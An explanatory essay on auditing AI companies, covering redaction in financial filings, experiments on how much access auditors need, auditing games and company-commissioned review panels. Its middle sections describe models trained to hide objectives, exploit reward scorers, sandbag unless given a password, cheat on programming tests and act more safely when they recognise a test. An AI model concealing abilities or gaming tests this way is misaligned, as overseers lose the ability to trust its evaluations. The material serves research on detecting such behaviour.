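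Those two conditions are in tension. Hayoung Yoon, an accounting professor who studies these filings, points out in SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023) that information useful enough to harm a company in a competitor's hands is likely to matter to investors too. One contract she and her co-authors examined was for aloe vera gel, and the details at issue included prices and quantities. METR faced the same difficulty with Anthropic's redactions.

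In *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering*, Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016) studied 2,199 companies that went public from 1996 to 2011 and found that nearly 40% redacted something when they did so. The companies that redacted look a good deal like AI developers. They were younger, spent more on research, had venture capital behind them and worked in more competitive industries.

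Companies that redacted information sold their shares at a larger discount. Shares usually rise on their first day of trading, which means the company sold them too cheaply. The average rise in the sample was about 21%, and Boone and colleagues estimate that redaction added about seven percentage points. On a share sold for $10, that is an extra 70 cents that went to the new investors instead of the company. Redacting companies also took 13 days longer to go public, and their share prices were more volatile for three years afterwards.

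Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found related effects among companies that filed redacted contracts. Traders protect themselves against dealing with someone better informed by widening the gap between the prices at which they will buy and sell a share, and this part of the gap grew. Fewer shares changed hands, and it took less trading to move the price. Companies were less likely to redact when they were about to issue long-term debt, presumably because lenders would have charged them more for the uncertainty.

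So investors are at least somewhat suspicious of missing information, which fits the theory better than the laboratory result does. But they suspect honest and dishonest companies alike, as in the models where publication is costly.

### Honest secrets and bad news

Many of the companies did have something worth protecting. Those that redacted information when they went public had higher profits and faster sales growth over the next three years than others in their industries. Their founders and early investors also sold their shares more slowly, as people would if they expected the hidden details to prove valuable.

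Verrecchia and Weber found, however, that companies making losses were more likely to redact. Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, looked for signs that managers were hiding problems. Outsiders can't see what managers know, so the researchers used unusual levels of short selling (bets that a share price will fall) as a stand-in, because short sellers and managers tend to have overlapping information. On this measure, companies also redacted to conceal bad news. The measure is indirect, though, and short sellers might be reacting to the redaction itself or to some other weakness in the company.

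Managers may also have personal reasons to redact. In *Takeover Threats and Mandatory Disclosure Avoidance*, Bao, Su and colleagues found that managers who faced a possible takeover redacted more. Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders who sold shares after their company filed a redacted contract made larger profits over the following six months, particularly when the company had private bad news or trade secrets. These profits suggest that the redacted passages were material.

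Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They followed share prices for 253 trading days after each filing made from January 2007 to April 2019. Prices took longer to reflect information about companies that had redacted. Insiders also bought and sold more shares immediately after the redacted filings.

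Until 2019, companies needed the SEC's permission before redacting. Since then they have been able to redact without prior approval, a change that bears directly on AI audits. According to SMU Cox, redactions became 23% more frequent. Thompson and colleagues also found that insider trading around redacted contracts became more pronounced, although prices did not absorb information any more slowly than before. They concluded that weaker oversight may not be in investors' interests. One would expect more redactions once companies no longer needed prior approval, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in business after 2019 could account for part of the increase.

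AI companies that negotiate a right to redact are like American companies since 2019, which no longer need the SEC's prior approval to redact, or freer, since no statute defines what AI companies may remove. Requiring an independent reviewer to approve each redaction would recreate the pre-2019 system. The SEC's record suggests that such a reviewer would help somewhat but would still allow companies to withhold important material, because the evidence of slow price adjustment and insider trading comes largely from the years when the SEC was approving requests.

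### What carries over to AI companies

The Gujarat study found that the same audit firms behaved differently under different contracts. This probably applies to AI auditing too, because it concerns how people respond to clients who can dismiss them rather than anything specific to waste water. It also suggests that AI evaluators need sound contracts even if they have integrity.

Gujarat's remedy would be harder to use with AI companies. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so the researchers could assign auditors by lottery. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and few organisations can examine them. The evaluators also specialise, so a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to judge a company's monitoring of its AI agents. With so few companies, no experiment could measure the effect of a reform nearly as precisely as the researchers did in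 Gujarat.

Random re-checks look more practical, because they need only one other competent team. A second evaluator could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, with the same access. The company would have to give both teams access, and it could undo much of the benefit if it also chose the second team.

Re-checks also depend on an agreed way to measure. The colleges in Gujarat tested for the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, with the same equipment, and the bonus formula subtracted one reading from the other. There is no such instrument for the risk that a company might lose control of a model. Two honest evaluators can interpret the same evidence differently, and a bonus for agreement might lead them to copy each other. It would be safer to begin with things people can count, such as the share of internal AI use that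 a company monitors, or the number of promised safety tests it completed.

The financial penalty that investors can impose may be the hardest part to reproduce. Investors who distrust a redacted contract can offer less for the shares, and the company bears the loss on its first day of trading. Members of the public who distrust a redacted safety report cannot penalise the company this way. Large customers could demand fuller reports before signing a contract, insurers could charge more when a company withholds evidence, and regulators could treat an unexplained gap as a reason to inspect. In Gujarat the regulator received the auditors' full reports and could cut off a plant's electricity, so the experiment provides little evidence of what honest auditing achieves when only the public reads the reports, and only in edited form.

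## Experiments on how much access an AI auditor needs

What an auditor finds depends partly on what the company lets it see. AI researchers can test this more directly than people in most fields, by building a model with a known defect, giving auditors different amounts of access and counting how often the auditors find it. Each experiment gives a rough estimate of d, the chance that an auditor finds a serious defect, for one type of defect and one type of access.

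### The ladder of access

| What the auditor gets | What it consists of | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model's answers to the auditor's queries | Run test sets, try to provoke bad answers |
| Word probabilities | How likely the model rated each possible next word | Use those ratings to guide further attacks |
| Internal activations | The numbers a model computes on the way to an answer | Look for signs of deception or hidden knowledge |
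| Weights | The learned numbers that define the model | Train it further to bring out dormant abilities |
| Training data | The text and examples the model learned from | Trace a fault to its source |
| Documents, logs and staff | Records of what the company did, and the people who did it | Check decisions and safeguards, design better tests |

The table draws on categories from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which adds "grey-box" access for the many partial forms between black-box and white-box, and "outside-the-box" access for training data and company records. Companies don't have to grant these in order, and could show an auditor their incident logs without giving it access to the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats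 the time an evaluator gets as part of its access.

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, companies gave outside auditors little more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues saw several problems with this. Auditors can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs. Because they see only outputs, they can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model itself or from a filter that the company may later change. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

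Apollo Research (2026) gives another reason for deeper access. Some models can tell a test from real use and may behave more safely when they recognise a test. If a model is also capable of deception, its good answers in tests are weak evidence of what it will do later.

Black-box testing still has advantages. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider it the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of AI system, shows how the system would behave in practice and is less risky for the company than deeper access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

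This debate is mostly about which techniques each kind of access allows. It says little about how much better the resulting audit would be.

### Access, data and computing power on three tasks

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure the difference. Their "auditor" was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained to detect one property of another model. They varied three resources together:

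- Access: the probe received the model's answer only, then the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then its internal layers one at a time, working back from the output towards the input.
- Data: the number of queries, or recorded conversations, available to the probe.
- Computing power: the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times, changing the random starting point and the data.

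One task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushed some towards large gaps and others towards small ones, and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate.

Another task was to catch a developer who falsifies evidence. Suppose an auditor asks how a lending model treats an applicant it would reject. The developer finds a similar applicant whom the model accepts and presents that person's result, including the data from the model's internal layers, as the answer. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and tested whether the probe could pick out the manipulated responses.

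The lie detection experiments used four large language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, with sizes in billions of parameters). In an existing set of conversations, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the instructions called for deception and the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

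The fairness score is the average error in the estimated gap, so lower is better. The other two tasks use AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (error) | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a probe of at least 10,000 parameters | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
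| Manipulated answers (AUROC) | Rises by about 0.19 in total | Rises up to about 100 queries per model, then levels off | Little change beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Rises by 0.17 without internal layers, or 0.06 with them | Rises by 0.035 at most, given 3,000 conversations |

The level of access hardly mattered for measuring fairness gaps. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups' average model outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the main difficulty is having too few of them. For example, if a model accepts half the people in each group, a simple estimate from 100 queries split evenly between the groups has a standard error of 0.10. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 400 queries.

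With manipulated answers, a probe that received only the model's final prediction scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had, because the developer had chosen a plausible answer that showed no sign of belonging to someone else. Access to the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably carries traces of the original query that later layers have lost, so it can reveal a mismatch. Averaged over all data and computing budgets, full access raised the score to only about 0.69. A more determined developer might also fake the internal layers, though faking several consistent layers is harder than changing one answer.

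In lie detection, almost all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, and the size of the benefit varied by model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A rule about how much access auditors need could therefore be wrong for other models if it is based on tests of only one.

### The exchange rate between resources

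Goyal and colleagues also asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more of another resource, such as data. They drew lines through the combinations of resources that gave equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. If the same line passes through "little access, much data" and "much access, little data", an auditor can substitute one for the other. The slope of the line shows how much more data is needed to make up for a given loss of access.

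In lie detection, access to one internal layer helped slightly more on average than thirty times as much data. The average score was 0.92 with 100 conversations and one internal layer, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. On Mistral, however, extra data could make up the difference. With both 3,000 conversations and one internal layer, the average score rose to 0.98. In the manipulation task, extra queries did not help an auditor limited to final predictions.

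When negotiating with a fairness auditor, a company that wants to protect a model's internals could offer more queries instead, and the audit would lose little. But an auditor who suspects the company of doctoring its answers should refuse this offer.

More access sometimes made lie detection worse. The researchers tested their lie-detecting probes on kinds of lie missing from the training data, such as a model denying that it knew something after a user revealed a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie it fell to about 0.5 for both Llama and Mistral, and adding internal layers made the probe somewhat worse. The probe may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. Real auditors usually face this problem, since they don't know in advance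 what kind of lie to expect.

The numbers shouldn't be copied directly into a contract or a law. Two of the three tasks used toy classifiers with five inputs each. The probes learned from correctly labelled examples, which an auditor of a real company may not have. A different method might also do better with the same resources. "Computing power" meant only the size of the probe, whereas a real auditor could use far more computing power to run the model. The experiment didn't test access beyond the model's internal layers, so it doesn't estimate what weights, training data or company records would add.

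### Auditing games with hidden flaws

Unlike a human investigator, a probe can't follow up a hunch. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask other people to find it without telling them what it is.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send the model questions and receive answers through an API did not.

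The result is weaker evidence for deeper access than it first appears, because only one of the four teams had restricted access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance of it being that team. Differences in skill could also explain the result. The researchers couldn't settle the matter by running the game again with the same people, who by then knew the secret. The game also included no sound models, so it could not show how often a team would wrongly flag one.

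*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both sandbagging models and sound ones. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A red team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five versions of the same language model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but the red team had given some of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to create false leads. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

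The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. The probes detected deception in a sandbagging model, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team found the probes' results hard to trust.

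In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed at full strength, and the team found the one it had missed. But the same training also improved some of the sound models, so better performance did not prove sandbagging. The team still got three of the five wrong, slightly worse than would be expected from random guessing.

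These auditors had access to the models' internals, could retrain them and spent 240 person-hours, but still couldn't reliably tell good models from bad. The test was harsh because the red team had trained the models specifically to fool them, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to a fault that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice round.

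### Replacing the human teams with AI agents

Researchers can repeat an investigation as often as they like with an AI agent, because it can start each time with no memory of the last. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests or cheating on programming tests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

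The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. This tool gave the model being audited raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and used a second AI model to supply a wide variety of openings. Without the second model, raw text was no more useful than ordinary chat, because the agent often didn't use it.

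White-box tools were less successful. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most effectively not to confess. One tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

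These results weaken the claim that auditors always need white-box access, though less than they first appear to. A public chat window doesn't let users feed in raw text or write the first words of the model's reply, so auditors would still have to ask the developer for some of the best "black-box" tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave different traces from a fault that develops throughout a model's training. More capable agents may make better use of internal data. Even so, a company could meet a demand for activations without helping the auditor do a better job.

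### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make evaluators' results useful now that key AI companies have committed to letting outsiders see their operations. Access gives an auditor the chance to find a problem, but readers also need some reason to believe the auditor would have found it.

One model in AuditBench cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool picked out activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue. But agents with this tool asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. An audit report could truthfully have listed "full access to internal activations" and still been wrong.

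A regulator or donor could test an auditor before relying on it by giving it ten models with known flaws, mixed with some sound ones. Suppose one team finds nine of the flaws and another, with the same access, finds three. If one company in five has a serious defect, and everything an auditor finds reaches the public, the chance of a defect after a clean report is about 2% for the better team and about 15% for the other. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. Readers would learn even more from a record of the auditor's past hits and false alarms.

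### Records and interviews

All of these experiments test models, while an audit of governance depends on messages, logs and people's memories. No number of queries to a model can replace a missing email. For this reason, Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. A few evaluators have come close to that at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their framework to documentation and logs. One way would be to create the archive of a fictional company, hide a governance failure in it, and give different teams the policies alone, the policies and logs, or the policies, logs and interviews with people playing the staff. Researchers could then count how often teams with each level of access found the failure.

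The interviews would be the least realistic part, because actors have no careers to protect. A real employee may be careful about criticising a manager, particularly if the company chose who would speak to the auditor. Accounting and safety inspection may be better guides to how employees behave in these interviews than any experiment with models.

### Giving access without leaks

Companies often resist deeper access because they fear for their trade secrets. The simplest solution is a secure room where the auditor works on a machine the company controls and leaves without copying anything. Casper and colleagues include secure research environments among their proposed safeguards, along with legal protections that auditors in other industries already use. AI evaluators have worked in company offices on company equipment, and the same arrangement is suitable for reading documents and interviewing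 staff as well as testing models. However, the company can probably see what the auditor reads and which tests it runs.

Evaluators must also prevent leaks on their own side. METR lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its outputs, has new staff practise with mock questioning, and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Staff can easily reveal information by accident, such as when a calendar entry appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Even telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a model may help them work out which models it does have access to.

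Auditors can also use a model's internals remotely. The company keeps the weights on its own hardware, runs the auditor's programs there and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a standard interface for it. Auditors would receive useful signals from inside the model but not its raw parameters, and a controlled channel would limit how much information could leave.

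The auditor also has to protect its test questions, because they can leak into the training data of later models. One study found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that usually either the evaluator hands over its questions or the developer hands over its model.

#### Secure enclaves

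Google DeepMind and several partners tried to avoid that choice with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it. Both parties check that this matches the software they agreed to.
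3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each can hide parts of its code from the other, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Both parties approve the code. The enclave runs the test, and the results go to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. In 2026, AVERI used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, on unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google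 DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, has since agreed to work on similar methods with the American government's AI testing centre, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

The pilot worked, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Enclaves protect a user well if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. A Google service signed and checked the fingerprint, and outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the software to confirm that it matched. Google also kept some of its code private because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew and accepted this. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, OpenMined and AVERI, disclose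 all these gaps.

Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, so the main expense is staff time for legal agreements and code review. Model size is a bigger technical obstacle. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many machines, and the project has not yet extended the method to such a cluster. The pilot kept the test questions secret, which makes a score more believable, but it gave evaluators only black-box access, so they could not look inside the model.

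#### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust in hardware. They let a company prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to one version of the model. It can then prove, for example, that this version had a fairness gap below 5%. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) proposed audits of this kind. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for frontier systems. A proof also confirms only that the company did the agreed calculation correctly, so the auditor still has to choose the right calculation and check that customers are using the same version of the model.

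## Cases of ethics boards, partnerships and consultants reviewing AI companies

In a real audit, the company picks its reviewers, negotiates what they may publish and decides whether to act on their findings. Experiments on access leave these decisions out, and the evidence on them comes from a handful of cases, several of which predate current frontier evaluations. The cases can be compared by who chose and paid the reviewers, what the reviewers could see, what they published and what changed.

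A case can show that a failure or a success is possible, but not how common it is. The known cases are also unrepresentative. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports, so outsiders mostly hear about reviews that a company wanted to publicise or that ended in a public quarrel. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup that when companies decide not to hire her, it is most often because their lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a problem they can't fix.

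### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded DeepMind Health in February 2016 to work with British hospitals. Its first product, an app called Streams, alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Many people disliked the idea of a Google company handling medical records, so DeepMind announced a panel of nine independent reviewers when it launched DeepMind Health. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked the reviewers himself and wrote that the company needed people who would "yell at us".

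The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes unusually generous terms for the reviewers. They worked unpaid, as a mark of independence, and elected their own chair, the former MP Julian Huppert. They signed no nondisclosure agreement and could speak to the press at any time. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could choose without the company's approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind paid the difference.

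The panel used this freedom to hire a security firm, which examined everything from the app's code to the physical security of the data centre. It published the firm's report in full, including a few minor weaknesses. Companies often cite security as a reason for redacting reports, but publishing this one in full gave DeepMind a reason to fix the weaknesses, and a year later the panel was satisfied with its response. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar exercise. It replied that it didn't need to, because it knew its software was secure.

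The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on the most controversial part of the project, the transfer of patient records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and that the hospital remained in control of the data. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, took the same view and ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it supplied patient details for testing. DeepMind paid for the opinion, but Huppert doubts the company knew which lawyers the panel had hired until afterwards.

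However, the panel did not always ask the obvious questions. The Royal Free project began with ambitions for AI and produced an app that used none, yet the reviewers told journalists that they had never discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the hospital had changed, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data*. Lack of time may partly explain this. Huppert told Quartz that the unpaid workload had become unsustainable for some members.

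The reviewers were free to publish because they had not promised to keep anything secret, but this also meant DeepMind couldn't tell them about matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that required a confidentiality agreement. METR made nearly the opposite arrangement with Anthropic in 2026. It saw a great deal, but much of its evidence was redacted. An auditor probably can't have both complete access and complete freedom to publish, at least while the company sets the terms.

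By the panel's second year, DeepMind Health had improved its work with patients and the public, which the reviewers had criticised. It had also replaced an ambiguous yes/no button in Streams, which clinicians used to indicate whether they would see a patient, with a clearer choice of three responses. It had published its hospital contracts with only minor redactions, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018).

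The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) describes changes to the panel's own terms. Reviewers would now receive £6,157 a year, which they had proposed so that people without a generous employer could afford to serve. They agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI, Suleyman, would make the final decision.

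In the same report, the reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered DeepMind Health to break a promise, or if its managers left. They recommended finding ways to make the company keep its public commitments even where the law did not require it. Huppert told BloombergQuint that DeepMind should put its promises of independence from Google into a binding, public form. King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's "robust challenges make us better".

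Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced it was transferring the health unit to Google. The move also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. The reviewers had seen the danger but had no power to stop the owner from reorganising. According to Huppert, neither team that took over the work has used an equivalent arrangement.

He calls the results "a mixed bag". The panel improved DeepMind's practices but did not show the public that the company was trustworthy. He partly blames other companies' reports. He says journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they took the panel's criticisms as hints of worse problems. If he is right, heavy redaction by other companies makes even an unredacted report less believable.

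### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included lawyers, computer scientists, civil rights specialists and former police chiefs. They could advise the company but could not approve or block a product. The first report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) explains that Axon chose the original members and the board suggested later ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

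Axon required its ethics board members to sign limited nondisclosure agreements, which DeepMind had not asked of its reviewers. Members could question engineers about products in development but could not discuss a product publicly until Axon announced it, so any product Axon dropped stayed secret. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, some partly because of the agreement. At the outset, more than 40 organisations signed an open letter calling real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical.

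Such an agreement also skews the public record towards open disputes. If the board privately talked Axon out of a bad idea, the public would never learn about it, so the board may have achieved more than outsiders can see.

Axon's ethics board had visible achievements. In 2019 it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed to keep it off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that the company later accepted nearly all of the board's advice on Fleet 3, which included automatic licence plate reading. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

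Axon's relationship with its ethics board broke down over a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year on the proposal and in May 2022 voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would have used the drone only when it might spare them from firing a gun. A few weeks later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to station such drones in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings, a use the board had never considered. The announcement came less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas.

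Axon had promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith argued in his defence that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to the Associated Press' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

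Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they objected to the company rushing ahead without them. Miles Brundage, one of the nine, later co-founded AVERI.

Resignation was the board's strongest sanction, and it led Axon to pause the drone project for a while. In January 2023 the former members published their reasons for voting against the pilot, along with safeguards they had wanted, including a ban on drones that fire autonomously. Their main worries, according to the Policing Project (2023), were that police agencies often fail to enforce their own policies and that Axon couldn't properly vet the people who would fly the drones. Axon's announcement had probably freed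 them to publish, since their duty of confidentiality ended when a product became public.

The members who left Axon's ethics board also lost their access to the company. Axon replaced the board with a council led by an Axon executive vice president. When The Markup checked in 2023, it found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker.

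Axon also eventually returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that could detect about 7,000 people on watch lists, the Associated Press reported. Smith called it early research and said the technology had become much more accurate. He may be right, and the 2019 board had left open revisiting the question if accuracy improved. Friedman argued that Axon should publish the evaluations behind the claim, which the old board could have asked to see.

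DeepMind's and Axon's panels both ended after the company made a decision without their consent. Two cases are too few to show how often such panels end this way. Even if these were a random sample of all such panels, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that end this way would run from 16% to 100%.

### Audits of hiring software

Companies more often commission a single audit than a standing panel. Two well-known examples come from firms that sell software for screening job applicants.

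HireVue's software scores applicants on recorded video interviews and computer games. In 2020, after years of criticism, the company hired ORCAA to audit the software for bias. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive at the time, explained the motive by saying of people worried by the technology, "we want to ease their concerns", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

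ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for people early in their careers. The tests produced scores for qualities such as adaptability and problem solving. Employers then interviewed the top-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

ORCAA relied largely on interviews. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system might fail them. It then worked with HireVue to rank the concerns and list remedies. The Markup reported that the auditors did not examine the algorithms' code or training data, although HireVue said it had not restricted their access. ORCAA also accepted the company's word that it had carried out the remedies.

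The audit found that HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little material for the algorithm, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause. HireVue closed the gap by letting the algorithm score those answers too. That made the treatment more equal, but it isn't evidence that the scores were fair.

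The dispute began when HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release. HireVue quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited example "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the example was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one, and that the audit was not comprehensive.

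Several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that its press release had named the specific use, that anyone could read the full report, and that the example overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates take. The first two points are true, but HireVue had still contradicted its auditor on how far the finding applied beyond one product, which a potential customer or job applicant would most want to know.

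Readers could catch the contradiction only because HireVue had published ORCAA's report. If it had released only the conclusion, they would have seen just "work as advertised". O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit, so the auditor was little help in correcting the record. It would therefore be useful for an auditor's contract to include a right to correct the client's public summary, alongside any limits on redaction.

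Computer scientists at Northeastern University took a different approach with pymetrics, which uses games to screen job applicants. They examined its source code and data to check whether the software did what the company claimed. HireVue's chief data scientist called the two audits "very different", according to HR Brew. Pymetrics paid for the Northeastern audit, but the contract allowed the researchers to publish their findings whatever the result. Company employees also co-wrote the resulting paper, which makes it harder for readers to tell the auditors' judgement from the client's.

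The main claim tested concerned the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, each group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.93 and the test satisfies the rule. If only 55% of women pass, the ratio falls to 0.73, below the required 0.8.

The researchers found that pymetrics' software did broadly what the company said. Their audit provided stronger evidence than ORCAA's interviews, but on a narrower question. It did not test whether the games identify good employees, and software that chose applicants at random would also tend to satisfy the four-fifths rule. ORCAA's interviews brought out the worries of candidates with disabilities, which an auditor who only read code would probably have missed. A good audit of hiring software would need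 both code review and interviews.

### Microsoft's outside reviews

Microsoft has twice used the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate how Israeli authorities used technology it had financed or sold.

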